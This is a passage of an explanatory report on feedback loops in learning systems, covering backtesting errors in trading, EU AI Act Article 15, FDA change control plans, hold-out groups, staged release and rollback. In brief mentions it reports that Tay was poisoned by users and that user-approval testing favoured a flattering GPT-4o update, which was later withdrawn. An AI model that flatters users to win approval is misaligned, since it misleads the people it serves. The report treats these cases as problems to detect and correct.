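Suppose a program forecasts μ perfectly and places an order equal to its forecast. If μ averages zero with a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 0.25, the average squared error is 0.25 + β². The error is 0.25 in a market that does not react (β = 0) and 1.25 in a market where β is −1, but a test on recorded data gives 0.25 for both.

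The program's own trading records may not help either. If the program always places the same order after the same signal, the data show only the combined effect of the signal and the order. To separate them, the firm has to vary the orders for reasons unrelated to the signal, for example by skipping some at random.

A test on recorded data can also favour the wrong forecast. In Schmitt's example, the return without trading equals a signal plus noise. The full forecast equals the signal, and the cautious forecast is a quarter of it. When traders act on a forecast, their orders lower the return by 1.35 × α × the forecast, where α measures how heavily they trade on it. The table shows each forecast's average squared error.

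| Trading on the forecast (α) | Full forecast | Cautious forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| 0.6 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 1.42 | 0.48 |

Above an α of about 0.44, the cautious forecast is more accurate than the full one. At an α of 0.8, a full forecast of 1 attracts so much buying that the return averages −0.08. For the same signal, the cautious forecast of 0.25 attracts less buying, and the return averages 0.73. The best forecast would be 0.48, because the return would then also average 0.48, but a firm can calculate this only if it knows how strongly the market reacts.

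The example measures accuracy, not profit, and its numbers do not come from a real market. It also does not discredit every test on recorded data, because Schmitt proves that the two risks are close when the orders are small or the market barely reacts to them. Testing on old prices may therefore be safe for a complicated model that controls little money but unsafe for a simple model that controls a lot.

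### Which systems the EU's feedback rule covers

The EU's AI Act explicitly addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must eliminate the risk that "possibly biased outputs" will affect the system's later inputs, or reduce it "as far as possible". They must also take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain.

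This rule does not cover a program that never learns, even if the program creates a strong feedback loop, as the selling program did in 2010. The article's broader duty to make high-risk systems resilient to faults would still apply. The rule may not cover periodic retraining either. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". If staff retrain a model once a year on data it influenced, the feedback loop is the same, but the adaptation is not automatic.

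If read narrowly, the word "biased" leaves another gap in the rule, because accurate predictions can also create feedback loops. For example, a hospital may correctly predict that a patient will return and give the patient extra care, which can make the next set of training data misleading.

Article 15 separately requires protection against data poisoning, but it describes the attackers as "unauthorised third parties". Tay's attackers were ordinary users doing what the service allowed. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in the article.

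Technical standards should eventually clarify what "as far as possible" means in practice. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, only one of the requested standards for high-risk systems had come out, and it covered quality management.

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device that an outside body must assess, or because its use is listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives credit scoring, exam scoring and sorting job applications as examples. Annex III's financial entries cover the creditworthiness of individuals and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not trading. The feedback rule therefore doesn't apply to an agent that trades shares for a fund, though the EU's trading rules still do. The feedback rule also doesn't normally apply to software that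 values houses or suggests code.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties because standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation does not specify whether learning counts as a change of design. If learning does not count, a lender's model released in November 2027 could keep learning for years without being subject to the feedback rule.

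### Changes that the developer plans in advance

A high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. The European Commission's *Article 43* page describes an exemption for systems that keep learning. It covers changes that the developer had already determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper with support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, argues that learning after approval must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Developers have a large say in those limits because they carry out the assessment themselves for every Annex III category except biometrics. CERRE points out that a broader initial assessment can avoid new ones later.

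What a rule limits matters as much as how strict the limit is. Suppose a lender promises that its credit model will stay at least 90% accurate. If the model learns to reject everyone in one neighbourhood, the lender gets no more repayment data from there, and accuracy among the remaining borrowers may even rise. The accuracy limit would not detect this change, but a limit on how far approval rates can move would.

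An update that stays within its own limits can also cause problems in another system. CERRE describes a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to decide how readily to sound an alarm afterwards. If an approved update moves 100 elderly patients from high to low risk, the second system will be slower to sound an alarm for them, although nobody has changed or retested it.

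### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical software propose future changes in a *predetermined change control plan*. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance on them for AI devices two years later. If the agency authorises a plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application.

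The guidance asks for three things:

- a description of each planned change, including whether updates will be automatic and whether every site will get the same version
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each version, with pass marks fixed in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together.

A plan for software that detects strokes on brain scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that each version released finds at least 90% of the strokes in a test. The plan could not allow the software to start diagnosing tumours, because changes have to stay within the device's intended use.

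Frequent updates make a fixed pass mark less reliable. If an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the manufacturer tests 20 such versions, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A test on stored scans also cannot measure how patients' outcomes would change if doctors acted on the new version, because those outcomes have already been recorded.

It is unclear how many approved devices keep learning in use. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 entries in 2025 but did not show which ones kept learning. In 2019 the agency described the AI software it had cleared as typically "locked", meaning that the same input always gives the same result. Counting the authorised plans would not give the number either, since a plan can also cover versions that the manufacturer trains and tests before release. Learning in use seems to be rare,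 so there is little experience of how well a plan controls it.

### A hold-out group and a frozen copy

Accuracy can be misleading once a system is in use. Fybish and Susnjak describe a model that predicts which patients will die. Doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment from patients with a poor prognosis, who then die as predicted. Suppose the model predicts that 100 patients will die. With full treatment, 60 of them would have died, but 90 die after doctors withdraw it from some of them. The model's accuracy for these patients appears to rise from 60% to 90%.

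A *hold-out group* is a random set of people or trades that the model does not influence. A *frozen copy* is an old version of the model that receives the same inputs as the live version but makes no decisions. Comparing the two versions' outputs shows how much learning has changed the model's behaviour, but not whether the model has changed the world. Using a hold-out group as well can show whether it has, as in this invented example.

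| | Frozen copy's error where the live model is in use | Frozen copy's error in the hold-out group |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | 5% | 5% |
| After an outside change | 9% | 9% |
| After the live model changed outcomes | 9% | 5% |

The frozen copy requires little more than the computing power to run it, but a hold-out group can harm patients. If a hospital withholds extra care from 500 high-risk patients, and the care would have kept one in ten of them from returning, withholding it leads to 50 avoidable readmissions. Fybish and Susnjak warn about this ethical problem. They also describe a method that detects a model's influence without a hold-out group, but it requires deliberate errors in some cases.

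The main drawbacks of randomly skipping orders to measure their effect on a market are delay and lost trades. Suppose an order moves a return by 0.05 percentage points, while returns vary by 1 percentage point for other reasons. A program that skips half its orders at random then needs about 6,400 opportunities to trade before the estimated effect is likely to be twice its standard error. Schmitt proves that such random variation can identify short-term effects if they are proportional to order size.

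The method assumes that the program's trades do not affect the prices of the trades it skips. If it buys a share at 10:00 and skips an order at 10:01, the price at 10:01 may still reflect the purchase. Skipping all trades in some shares or on some days reduces the problem but leaves fewer cases to compare. The choice of outcome also matters, because a comparison based on users' approval, like OpenAI's test of the GPT-4o update, can favour flattery.

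### Staged release

A staged release starts a new version with a few users or a little money and expands it if nothing goes wrong. This can reveal faults that appear quickly at a small scale, but it is less effective at catching feedback loops that grow with the size of the release. For example, the earlier trading program with c = 2 would pass a trial with one copy because one copy settles, but two copies swing forever, and with three the swings grow.

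The firm could still get a warning from the trial if it measured the strength of the loop instead of only checking for failure. With one copy, each swing is half the size of the last. Three copies have three times the price impact, so the firm could predict that each swing would be one and a half times the size of the last. Schmitt recommends measuring performance at several levels of adoption for this reason. Real price impact usually grows more slowly than order size, so multiplying by three may overstate the danger.

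Waiting between stages delays improvements, and loops with slow results require long waits. Starting in two cities did not prevent Zillow's losses three years later, after it had changed how many homes it bought and how much it paid for them. Such trials are also legally uncertain in the European Union. CERRE explains that the AI Act exempts testing before release but not testing in real-world conditions. High-risk systems have a regulated route for real-world tests, but there seems to be none for other systems or for general-purpose models.

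### Limits on the size and speed of updates

Smaller updates can stop a learner from overreacting. The trading program with c = 0.8 had swings that grew by a quarter each round. If it moves only halfway from its old order to the newly calculated one each time, every swing is an eighth the size of the one before. Starting from 5, its orders become 5.63 and 5.55, close to the stable order of 5.56. Fybish and Susnjak describe methods that slow retraining for the same purpose.

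The same limit on update size slows a self-reinforcing loop but doesn't stop it. When purchases raised the program's return strongly (r = 3q and c = 2), its orders grew by half each round. With half-sized updates, they would still grow by a quarter each round. Stopping that growth requires a limit on total orders or exposure.

The time between updates should also depend on how long results take to arrive. Zillow held its homes for an average of 74 days in the third quarter of 2021. A model updated every five hours would go through about 355 versions before a typical home bought on the first day was resold. Less frequent updates give the firm time to see such results, but they leave the model out of date for longer when conditions change for reasons unrelated to the model's actions. The evidence for smaller updates comes mainly from mathematics and simulations.

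### Logs and rollback

A useful log records which version made each decision, what it did, and how likely it was to act differently. If a lender randomly approves one in ten applicants of a certain kind, it can give each of those loans ten times the weight in training. Ensign and colleagues used the same idea in their correction for police patrols, which worked in their model. Storing the log costs little compared with the occasional decisions that the firm must leave to chance.

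A system's direct influence is easier to identify from a log than its indirect influence. The selling program of 2010 could have subtracted its own sales from the volume it measured. In the earlier model of that loop, with ten trades for each contract sold, its sales would then have levelled off at about 2,800 contracts a minute instead of 5,400. But the nine further trades that followed each sale would still have looked like independent trading by others.

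*Rollback* restores an earlier version of the system. It does not detect a loop, so the firm needs the other measures to know when to use it. The firm also has to store old versions, and it loses whatever the system learned correctly after the restored version was saved. OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update is good evidence that rollback can undo a change in a model's behaviour, though the withdrawal took about a day. If an agent has a memory, the firm has to roll back its notes too.

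A restored model may have to work with prices, habits or patient records that its successor changed, because restoring the model does not undo those changes. In CERRE's hospital example, engineers might adjust the alarm system to the new risk ratings. If the hospital later restored the old ratings, the alarm system would no longer match them. The hospital would have to restore both systems together, or retest the alarm system with the old ratings.
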